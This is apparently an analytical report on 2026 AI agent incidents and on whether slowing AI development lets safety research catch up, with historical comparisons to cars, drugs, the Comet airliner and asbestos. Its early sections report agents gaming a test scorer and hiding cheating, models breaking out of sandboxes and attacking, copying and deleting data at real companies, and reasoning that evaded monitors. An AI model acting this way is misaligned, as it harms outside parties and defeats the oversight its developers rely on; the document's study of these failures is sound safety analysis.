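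METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour without payment and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the shared message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most often, they were trying to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. The agents made many attempts to hide their cheating from the scorer but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

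The agreement with OpenAI excluded how well the company's safeguards had worked, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that. OpenAI writes that it had not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, and that the monitors it had by August would have given a warning more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company has since given METR and three other groups a place inside it.

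OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reported three break-ins on 30 July and a fourth in September. All four happened in cybersecurity tests run by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly left the internet connected, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access.

| Model | What happened | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database | Ignored strong evidence that the systems were real |
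| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target |
| Internal research model | Entered the accounts of unrelated organisations | Misread the evidence at first, then stopped when it realised that they were real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January after failing to abort its task | Probably no worse than the others, on a first look |

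Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures because Claude had repeatedly written that everything was a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now sees two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

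Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. The tests seem to have been too similar rather than too few. The first three incidents involved six runs out of about 141,000. At that rate, 1,000 similar tests would have had about a 4% chance of producing even one break-in. But when Anthropic later built a simulated task that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time. Ten runs of that test would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Anthropic had never run a test that combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Extra testing time would have helped only if someone had used it to think of that situation.

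Other organisations had similar cases. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, CNN reported. Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies, according to The Indian Express. AISI reported in August that agents deliberately given internet access had taken sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and could not resume most of its work until around the start of October. Anthropic also paused some of its tests. The incidents therefore slowed testing for a while, even as GPT-6 Astra came out.

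### Whether the incidents prove a lag

The many incidents reported in one summer do not by themselves show that models suddenly outran their tests, because part of the cluster comes from people looking harder. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI had disclosed one, and the oldest of Anthropic's cases dated from January. METR had documented dozens more across all the major companies, as The Decoder reported, and wants companies to log them systematically. Without such logs, nobody can say how much of the increase comes from new incidents and how much from closer scrutiny.

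More testing also produces more incidents. Cybersecurity tests reward models for persisting and finding ways around obstacles, and companies run them many thousands of times. If a company runs ten times as many tests on the same model, it should expect about ten times as many break-ins. Break-ins still seem rare, since Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work and found no other case as serious as the four.

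Giving different models the same test allows a fairer comparison, because it removes the effects of wider use and better disclosure. Such tests have shown opposite trends. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. In Anthropic's simulation, however, the rate fell from about 80% for Mythos 5 to about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Greater ability does make some failures possible. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to finish a task, where earlier models had given up. But Anthropic's results suggest that better training can reduce such behaviour even as models become more capable.

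The incidents are stronger evidence that companies were slow to use safeguards they already had. OpenAI had working monitors but did not switch them on for the tests that most needed them. Anthropic believes its four cases would not have happened if its partner had cut off internet access as planned. A slowdown could give companies time to fix such problems, but better management could also fix them.

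That explanation is less convincing for the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic later checked whether its newer monitors would have caught it. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably, but those that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because the model's firm statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

### Tests that caught problems

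Tests show some clear progress on safeguards. According to the UK government's summary of AISI's first report on frontier AI trends, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra also came from tests before release, run in fully simulated environments that put no real systems at risk. AISI had turned off the filters designed to block such attacks, so the results do not show what customers could do with the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite the findings, but that same month it shelved the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after disappointing alignment tests.

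Problems are easier to fix when a company finds them during training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview had started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding many caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and continued from an earlier checkpoint.

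By spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards, faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards a model could win by cheating, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

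Anthropic later tested what such faults can do by training a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while none of the ordinary models in the same simulations behaved as badly. Some flawed environments still got through the new process, in part because human reviewers dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms.

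## How safety knowledge trailed technology in other industries

Cars, medicines, jet aircraft and asbestos all came into use before anyone had made them reasonably safe. In each case people noticed harm, researchers studied it, a government made a binding rule, and eventually something measurable changed. Some of these steps took weeks and others most of a century. For AI, the causes of these delays matter more than their length, because extra time would have shortened some delays but not others.

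### Cars

The harm from motor vehicles was obvious from the start. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 36 deaths in 1900, when Americans had 8,000 motor vehicles. By 1921 they had more than 10 million, and 13,253 people died that year. The annual figures add up to about 1.5 million deaths by the end of 1965.

For most of that time, governments and carmakers tried to improve roads and drivers rather than vehicles. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) explains that carmakers thought safety did not sell. In 1956 Ford advertised a car with many safety features, and when it sold badly, carmakers dropped safety from their sales pitches.

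The early research came largely from outside the industry. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash while training as a pilot in the First World War, suspected that the inside of a vehicle determined how badly a crash hurt people. In 1942 he founded a project on injuries in aircraft accidents, and in 1953 another on cars, and he used the statistics to lobby manufacturers, according to Gangloff's *Safety in accidents* (2013). Meanwhile, the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory was crashing cars in front of high-speed cameras. An insurance company sponsored its 1953 report, according to The Henry Ford's *Automobile Crash Safety Research*.

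By the late 1950s, engineers knew a good deal about how to build a safer car, but carmakers were not required to build one. The lawyer Ralph Nader attacked the industry for failing to do so in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965. General Motors hired private investigators to look for damaging information about him, and after this became public, national television carried a Senate hearing on the affair live. The Senate passed the vehicle safety bill by 76 votes to 0, and President Johnson signed it on 9 September 1966.

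It is hard to tell how much the 1966 law reduced road deaths. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 21.02 in 1923 to 5.50 in 1966 and 1.19 in 2024. The rate fell by about 3.1% a year before the law and 2.6% a year after it, so the long decline is not by itself evidence that the law worked. CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety*, a review by the US public health agency, calls the results of the 1966 legislation rapid, because death rates were falling by 1970.

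*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) uses 82 evaluations, which compared vehicles built just before and just after each technology arrived, to calculate how risky the average vehicle on the road was, apart from changes in roads, drivers and medicine. On a scale where 1955 is 100, the risk was still above 90 in 1975. Most of the early improvement in road safety came from other sources, including new motorways and baby boomers growing out of their most dangerous driving years. Vehicle risk fell slowly because old cars stayed on the road and few people wore seat belts (about 11% in 1981, according to the CDC). States began to require belt use in 1984, and the index then fell steadily, reaching 44 in 2012. Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012.

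### Medicines

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity. It shipped the "elixir" in September, and more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

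In this case, the law lagged behind the science. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys, and a few simple animal tests would have shown the danger. But US law did not require any tests or even prohibit the sale of a poisonous drug. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Almost all of the agency's 239 inspectors and chemists joined the search and, with local officials, recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

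A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years. According to the FDA, the public outcry led Congress to rewrite the bill's drug provisions and pass it. President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, requiring companies to test new drugs for safety before selling them.

Thalidomide was a harder problem because the testing that was done missed the danger. The German company Chemie Grünenthal sold it as a sedative from the late 1950s, and doctors soon prescribed it for morning sickness. Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, reports that it went on sale in 46 countries and was advertised as completely safe. Limited animal studies had suggested that it was not toxic, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. But mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to thalidomide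 than rabbits or primates. The drug also harms an embryo only between about days 20 and 36 after fertilisation, so a test at any other time would miss the effect.

The first clear warning about thalidomide concerned numbness and cramps, not birth defects. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter, published at the end of 1960, in which the British doctor Leslie Florence reported these symptoms in patients who had taken the drug for months. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently linked thalidomide to birth defects, which by then affected over 10,000 children. Vargesson notes that people still dispute what tests the drugmaker Grünenthal ran and when it learned of the danger.

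The United States did not approve thalidomide during those years. Frances Kelsey, the FDA doctor reviewing it, had seen the reports of nerve damage and worried about use in pregnancy, and the 1938 law let her keep asking for evidence. Congress still responded to the disaster abroad by passing another pending bill, the Drug Amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

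### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and a court of inquiry blamed a thunder squall. A second fell into the sea near Elba on 10 January 1954 with 35 people aboard. The airline, BOAC, suspended its Comet flights but resumed them on 23 March, before anyone had found the cause. Sixteen days later, a third Comet crashed near Naples, killing 21 people, and officials grounded the whole fleet. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* lists the three accidents.

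The investigators put an entire fuselage in a tank, filled it with water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure to imitate flights. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that they chose water because it compresses much less than air, which made the test safer. The cabin failed from metal fatigue, cracks that grow under repeated stress. The wreckage from Elba showed the same basic type of failure, according to the inquiry findings reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1 G-ALYP, Sunday 10 January 1954*. Later tests on another Comet produced 16 cracks at the corners of its windows, and nine of the cracks seemed about to spread suddenly.

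Engineers already knew about fatigue. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing a novel, Nevil Shute's *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner. De Havilland had tested part of a cabin for fatigue, but only after using the same part for a strength test at far more than normal pressure. That overload had made the metal more resistant to fatigue, so the test piece lasted much longer than the aircraft in service. Aerossurance describes a revision to British rules that followed on 1 July 1956, which required manufacturers to test a complete pressure cabin that they had not already used for strength tests.

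### Asbestos

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral that resists fire, came into industrial use in Britain around 1880. Factory inspectors reported in 1898 that its dust was harming workers, but the government did not order a full study for another thirty years. In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported that about a quarter of the 363 workers they examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Rules on dust followed in 1931, but they applied to asbestos factories and not to the builders and shipyard workers who cut and fitted the products.

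The cancer risk took longer to detect because cancer usually appears decades after a person breathes in asbestos dust. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll published a study of 113 men who had worked in dusty parts of an asbestos factory for at least 20 years. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national rates. Five years later, doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, most of them in people who had worked with asbestos or lived near the mines.

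Asbestos companies made the delay worse. In the 1930s, American producers paid for animal research on terms that let them decide what to publish. Lawsuits revealed much of their correspondence in the 1970s, and claims from sick workers drove the largest US producer, Johns-Manville, into bankruptcy in 1982. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999. Annual deaths there from mesothelioma rose from 153 in 1968 to more than 2,500 in much of the 2010s and started falling only around 2020, according to the Health and Safety Executive, the country's workplace regulator.

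### The intervals compared

| Case | Wide use | First evidence of harm | Systematic research | Binding rule | Measured effect | Harm to rule | Rule to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | 1921 | 1900 | 1953 | 1966 | 1984 | 66 years | 18 years |
| Elixir sulfanilamide (US) | September 1937 | October 1937 | October 1937 | June 1938 | 1961 | 8 months | 23 years |
| Thalidomide (sold worldwide, US law) | 1957 | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 | 1973 | 2 years | 11 years |
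| Comet (UK) | 1952 | 1953 | 1954 | 1956 | 1958 | 3 years | 2 years |
| Asbestos (UK) | About 1880 | 1898 | 1928 | 1931 | About 2020 | 33 years | About 90 years |

Wide use means the start of commercial sale or service, except for cars, where it means the year registrations passed 10 million. Harm is dated from the first recorded deaths or the first published warning, even if people misread the evidence at the time, as they did after the Calcutta crash. For thalidomide, the date is that of Florence's letter. A doctor had documented one malformed baby in 1956, but nobody linked the case to the drug until later.

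Research is counted from the first organised attempt to find the cause: DeHaven's car project, the American Medical Association's analysis of the elixir, Lenz and McBride's work, the water tank test, and the British government's asbestos study. The rule is the first that made manufacturers or factory owners address the danger.

The dates for measured effects are the least comparable because they mark different kinds of events. For cars, the date is 1984, when Kahane's index began to fall steadily. For the elixir, it is 1961, when doctors confirmed the harm from thalidomide, which the 1938 law had helped to keep out of American pharmacies. For the 1962 law, it is the year the economist Sam Peltzman estimated the law's costs and benefits. For the Comet, it is 1958, when a redesigned version entered service. For asbestos, it is the year mesothelioma deaths started to fall, a decline that owes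 more to later, stricter rules than to those of 1931.

Other reasonable start and end dates would change some intervals a great deal. If the interval for cars starts with Ford's 1956 safety campaign, when manufacturers plainly knew of improvements they could make, the delay before the law is 10 years instead of 66. If the interval for asbestos ends with the complete ban, it is 101 years instead of 33.

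The number of deaths does not explain how fast governments acted. Binding rules followed within three years of the Comet airliner's three crashes, which killed 99 people, and within eight months of the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings, which killed just over 100. Cars had killed about 1.5 million Americans before Congress set safety standards for them. An airliner that breaks up in the air gets a public inquiry, while a single car crash looks like a driver's mistake. Asbestos killed people one at a time, decades after exposure, so the pattern was visible only in statistics.

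Extra time would have helped most where nobody yet had the necessary knowledge. If Grünenthal had sold thalidomide in only one country for the first few years, doctors might have noticed the birth defects before women in 45 others took it. If BOAC had kept its Comets on the ground until the tank tests were finished, the 21 people near Naples would not have died. But selling cars more slowly between 1956 and 1966 would not have put seat belts in them, and Massengill could have tested its elixir in a few weeks. Those cases lacked a legal requirement, which Congress imposed only after a scandal or a disaster.

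### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. According to Futures Garden's *Collingridge Dilemma*, he concluded that people can manage this dilemma but not solve it.

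The elixir was relatively easy to recall. It had been on sale for about six weeks when the search began, and inspectors could recover nearly all of it bottle by bottle. Cars were harder to make safer, because Americans already had about 94 million of them when Johnson signed the 1966 act. Nine years later, Kahane's index had fallen by less than a tenth. Asbestos is even harder to remove, and it remains in the walls of many buildings long after the bans.

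A legislature can try to avoid choosing between regulating early and regulating late by passing a rule now that takes effect only under certain conditions. An article in the JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, proposes such contingent laws for AI, with different regulations applying automatically depending on the effects AI turns out to have. This would work well for harm that appears quickly and is reliably counted. A rule triggered by asbestos deaths would have taken effect decades too late, so a rule for slow or hidden harm would need an earlier trigger, such as exposure or, for AI, a dangerous ability found in a test.

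### Rules that came too early

These cases are a biased sample, because people are more likely to write histories of technologies that killed someone than of the many products that needed no special law. The table shows how long the delay lasted in some bad cases, but not how often new technologies turn out badly.

In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that lawmakers usually make the opposite mistake. He sees a recurring cycle in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The Catholic Church at first called printing a "divine art" but later banned books and required approval before publication. In 1954, after a psychiatrist blamed comic books for juvenile crime, Senate hearings frightened American publishers into adopting a code that restricted comics for decades. Early elevator laws included some odd rules, such as New York's ban on women operating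 elevators before 7 a.m. and Minnesota's license requirement for operators, which applied only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

Dickinson expects such laws to fail because legislators cannot know how a fast-moving technology will develop, large companies tend to shape the rules in their own favour, and rules go out of date because agencies find them so laborious to update. He prefers general law, above all the duty to take reasonable care, which judges can apply to any new product. That duty can be demanding, since a company cannot escape liability merely by showing that the rest of its industry is equally careless. This would matter if all AI developers tested too little.

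Some of this is persuasive, but Dickinson's examples are selected too. Printing and comics threatened beliefs and morals, and most people today think the censors were wrong, whereas cars and asbestos undoubtedly killed people. Dickinson acknowledges that early elevators were also dangerous, and he objects more to the process that produces such laws than to the safety standards in them.

General law also worked poorly in the cases in the table. Massengill broke no law by selling a poison. Asbestos workers won large judgments only after many were already dying, partly because the companies had concealed the evidence. One of Dickinson's own footnotes cites an 1895 case in which a Wisconsin court dismissed a claim against an elevator manufacturer because the injured person had no contract with it. Until courts abandoned that requirement, people injured by a defective product often could not sue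 its maker.

An essay in Lawfare makes a similar argument about AI companions, claiming that policymakers err far more often by acting rashly than by waiting. This is a judgement, since nobody has counted both kinds of error across a fair sample of technologies. The essay's suggestion that such laws should have a limited duration is sensible either way, because it forces legislatures to reconsider them when more is known.

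The best evidence that caution can lead to deaths comes from medicines. By the late 1960s, new drugs were often reaching patients abroad months or years before the FDA approved them. In an article excerpted in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson blame the 1962 law for six decades of lost lives, because it led companies to develop fewer useful drugs. They are right that its main new requirement, proof that a drug works, would have done little to stop thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The loss they describe is hard to measure because it consists largely of drugs that nobody developed.

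In 1992, drug companies began paying the FDA fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. Average approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues) attributes about two-thirds of the fall to the fees. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that earlier access saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe.

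That is a ratio of at least three to one in favour of speed, but the researchers estimated the economic gain from earlier sales and converted it into years of life, rather than counting patients who lived longer. The reform also kept the testing requirement and mainly shortened the wait for someone to read the results, so it is much better evidence for hiring more reviewers than for doing fewer tests. For AI, the equivalent would be more outside evaluators with earlier access, which could improve testing without delaying a release.

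### How far AI resembles these cases

AI most closely resembles these industries in having tests that gave false reassurance, where more of the same testing would have added little. De Havilland tested a cabin that no longer behaved like those in service, and researchers tested thalidomide on animals that were less sensitive to it than people. Anthropic's many cybersecurity tests also gave little sign of the recklessness that a differently designed test later revealed.

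OpenAI also repeated BOAC's mistake of resuming before it understood what had gone wrong. It let its tests continue after the outage that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

As with asbestos, the companies hold much of the evidence. AI companies have been more open with it than the asbestos producers were, but the public still depends on them to choose to look for evidence and disclose it, as Anthropic did with its break-ins. AI companies also have a weaker duty to test their products than drug companies do. OpenAI could release GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a safety report, whereas American companies have had to test new drugs for safety before selling them since 1938.

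Researchers were publishing papers on misaligned AI years before any agent attacked another company, whereas research on car crashes began half a century after the first deaths. The drawback of starting early is that much of the case for AI safety rests on predicted harm. Nader could point to nearly 50,000 deaths a year. By Amodei's own account, the Hugging Face attack did little economic damage, and the far worse attack he fears is a forecast. Dickinson's warning about regulating from fear therefore applies more strongly to AI than it would have to cars in 1966.

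The largest difference between aircraft and AI is the speed of change. The British authorities took about two years to get from testing the Comet in a water tank to a new rule, which was still useful because aircraft cabins fail in the same way from one model to the next. AI models change too fast for that kind of delay. They went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to solving most of it within about eight months, so a rule that took two years could apply to models several generations newer than those it was written for. Some AI models can also apparently tell when someone is testing them, which an aircraft cabin cannot do.

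The same speed could shorten the last interval in the table. Drivers took many years to replace their old cars, but a company that serves a model from its own computers can replace it for every customer within hours. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can collect all the copies the way inspectors collected the elixir. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so for some new abilities, that may be the only time to find a problem before the ability appears in models that nobody can withdraw.

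## Whether extra time would let safety research catch up

Supporters of a slowdown expect it to improve safety by giving researchers more time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. Companies could also fix faults they already know about, and outside evaluators and legislators could respond to current models instead of obsolete ones.

Extra time does not automatically improve safety. A company that slows down but moves its safety staff to product work gains no safety benefit. Anthropic's month-long freeze on its training environments in April 2026 is a small example of extra time improving safety, although it covered only one part of development.

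Making law takes longer. The rule that followed the Comet tests took about two years, and the 1938 US drug law took about five. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. One extra year would therefore mostly help with laws already drafted.

### One or two years, or many

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if the time came before models reached critical levels of capability and developers used it to advance alignment. In November, Amodei added that the right choices could make the risks "very small".

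The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI helps with the safety research. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than the time required, so he expects an international agreement will be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race.

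Neither side has shown how quickly risk would fall with time, but a made-up example helps explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 20% and each extra year of research halves it. Two years would cut the risk to 5%, but cutting it to 1% would take more than four. People who agree on how fast research reduces risk could therefore still ask for very different amounts of time, depending on how much risk they would accept.

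The rest of the disagreement is about what kind of problem alignment is. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei believes that well-run, moderately cautious companies can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts they will do the same for superintelligent ones. If careful engineering is enough, a year or two of it could achieve a lot. Anthropic's four break-ins support that view to some extent, since a properly disconnected network would have prevented them.

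If alignment needs new theory, a year or two of extra time may achieve little. The online essay *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that it needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, in which each step depends on the one before. Extra staff and AI agents would do little to shorten such work. One answer is to build an AI just trustworthy enough to take over the remaining research, so that people need not align a superintelligence themselves. But they would have to know they could trust it with work too difficult for them to check.

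OpenAI has suggested that safety research could help people decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. The first months of a slowdown could therefore be especially valuable, because researchers could use them to find out how much more time they need.

### Problems that only capable models have

Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter is that if a problem appears only in capable models, researchers cannot solve it by stopping before those models exist. This argument fits some research areas much better than others.

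| Research area | Does it depend on frontier models? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and awareness of being tested | Mostly | Weak models do these things rarely or badly |
| Cooperation among many agents | Mostly | The agents must be able to carry out long tasks |
| Monitoring and control | Partly | Researchers can design a method on weaker models but must test it again on stronger ones |
| Interpretability | Partly | Small models are easier to study, but the results may not carry over |
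| Filtering or removing dangerous knowledge | Partly | Small models suffice for early experiments, though larger ones may relearn the material more easily |
| Network isolation and incident records | No | Companies can use ordinary engineering |
| Audits, safety standards and liability law | No | Governments and companies can start before a dangerous model exists |

Even where the argument fits best, researchers can partly get around it, for example by making a model misbehave on purpose, as Anthropic did by training one on 80 flawed environments. Such an experiment shows what can go wrong but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training would produce the same behaviour.

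Taken to its limit, the dependence argument would also rule out ever slowing down, because next year's models will always offer more to study than this year's. A slowdown makes most sense when models already show the worrying behaviour but cannot yet do irreparable damage, and Amodei thinks that time has come. AISI found that newer models can solve harder problems without writing down their reasoning, so waiting a year may also make some questions about how models reason harder to answer.

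### Whether progress would jump after a pause

Critics of pauses worry about an overhang, a stock of unused improvements that builds up while training is paused. If chips, algorithms and data keep improving, the first company to resume training could skip several steps at once.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful, which is roughly what researchers have estimated for recent years. "Effective compute", the product of the two, then grows 13.5-fold a year. Suppose also that each multiplication of effective compute by the same factor adds the same amount of capability. Algorithms then account for

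ln 3 / ln 13.5 ≈ 42%

of a year's progress, and compute for the other 58%. The lasting effect of a one-year pause depends on which of them keeps growing:

| What grows during the pause | Effective compute available afterwards | Delay that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Both chips and algorithms | 13.5 times as much | None |
| Chips only | 4.5 times as much | About 5 months |
| Algorithms only | 3 times as much | About 7 months |
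| Neither | The same | 12 months |

These figures are pessimistic because they assume that a company can use everything it has saved up on the first day. In practice, engineers learn to manage a very large training run partly by running slightly smaller ones.

Even if a year-long pause leaves no lasting delay, it need not make dangerous models arrive sooner than they otherwise would. No new frontier models would appear for a year, and then a year's progress would arrive at once. Researchers would never get to study the models in between, which would be a serious loss if safety research depends on studying frontier models.

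A hardware overhang arises when companies keep buying chips during a pause but are not allowed to use them for larger training runs. It does not arise if the agreement also limits chips, or if companies order fewer because they can no longer train bigger models. They probably would not order fewer, since they also need chips to serve customers. But using those chips for training after the pause would mean taking them away from paying customers, which would limit the jump in the size of training runs.

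An algorithmic overhang is harder to prevent. A limit on large training runs does not stop researchers from looking for better training methods in small experiments. This is one reason Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, with other research continuing, will postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The overhang would be small if the pause also covered capabilities research, or if new methods needed large-scale experiments to work. A ban on capabilities research would be hard to enforce because it is hard to define what counts as capabilities research.

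A data overhang could consist of new training environments, records of how customers use models, and examples written by experts. It matters little if the most useful data has to come from models that do not exist yet, or if tasks prepared for one generation of models are too easy for the next. It also does little to speed up a company that already has more data than it can vet, as Anthropic did in the spring. However, a company that resumed training in a hurry might use the unvetted data anyway.

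Pacing should produce a smaller overhang than a complete stop, because companies would keep training intermediate models. A pause could also end in stages, with a higher limit every few months.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The value of an extra year depends on how much AI would otherwise improve during it. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities combines results from many benchmarks. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. Progress clearly sped up, but it has been steady since. A new training technique can explain a single speedup, so the index is not evidence that AI is now improving itself at an ever faster rate.

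OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At the time of the report, its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not what they discover. OpenAI believes its agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research but expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest.

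Researchers' impressions of their own speed can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Models have improved greatly since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to prefer measurements to surveys.

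Tests of AI agents' research ability give mixed results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex programming tasks related to running models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

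A whole research project is harder than a four-hour task. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Sol achieved 15% of the paper's gains, after an adjustment for how slowly its method ran, and Fable 5 achieved none. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training also fell short. This was a single task, and Owen and Bye note that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

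Two statements from Google in autumn 2026 seem to contradict each other. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It said AI was automating parts of the work but humans remained involved. Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. But on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

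Both can be true. Kavukcuoglu was using the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is compatible with humans staying involved. Speeding up part of a job also has a limited effect on the whole. If AI can do a share p of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research overall becomes only 1.8 times as fast. The companies may also emphasise different things to different audiences, because they have to show in a safety report that a model is under control but can advertise progress in an interview. The October report is the better evidence because it describes measurements, but seven weeks passed between the two statements, and Google may have sped up in that time.

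*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that outside experts disagree about AI's growing role in research. Some see it as a step towards full automation and rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Whether AI helps safety research as much

OpenAI says that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. If so, AI could also speed up safety work, and a slowdown would delay some of that help. But Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt alignment would keep up with capabilities.

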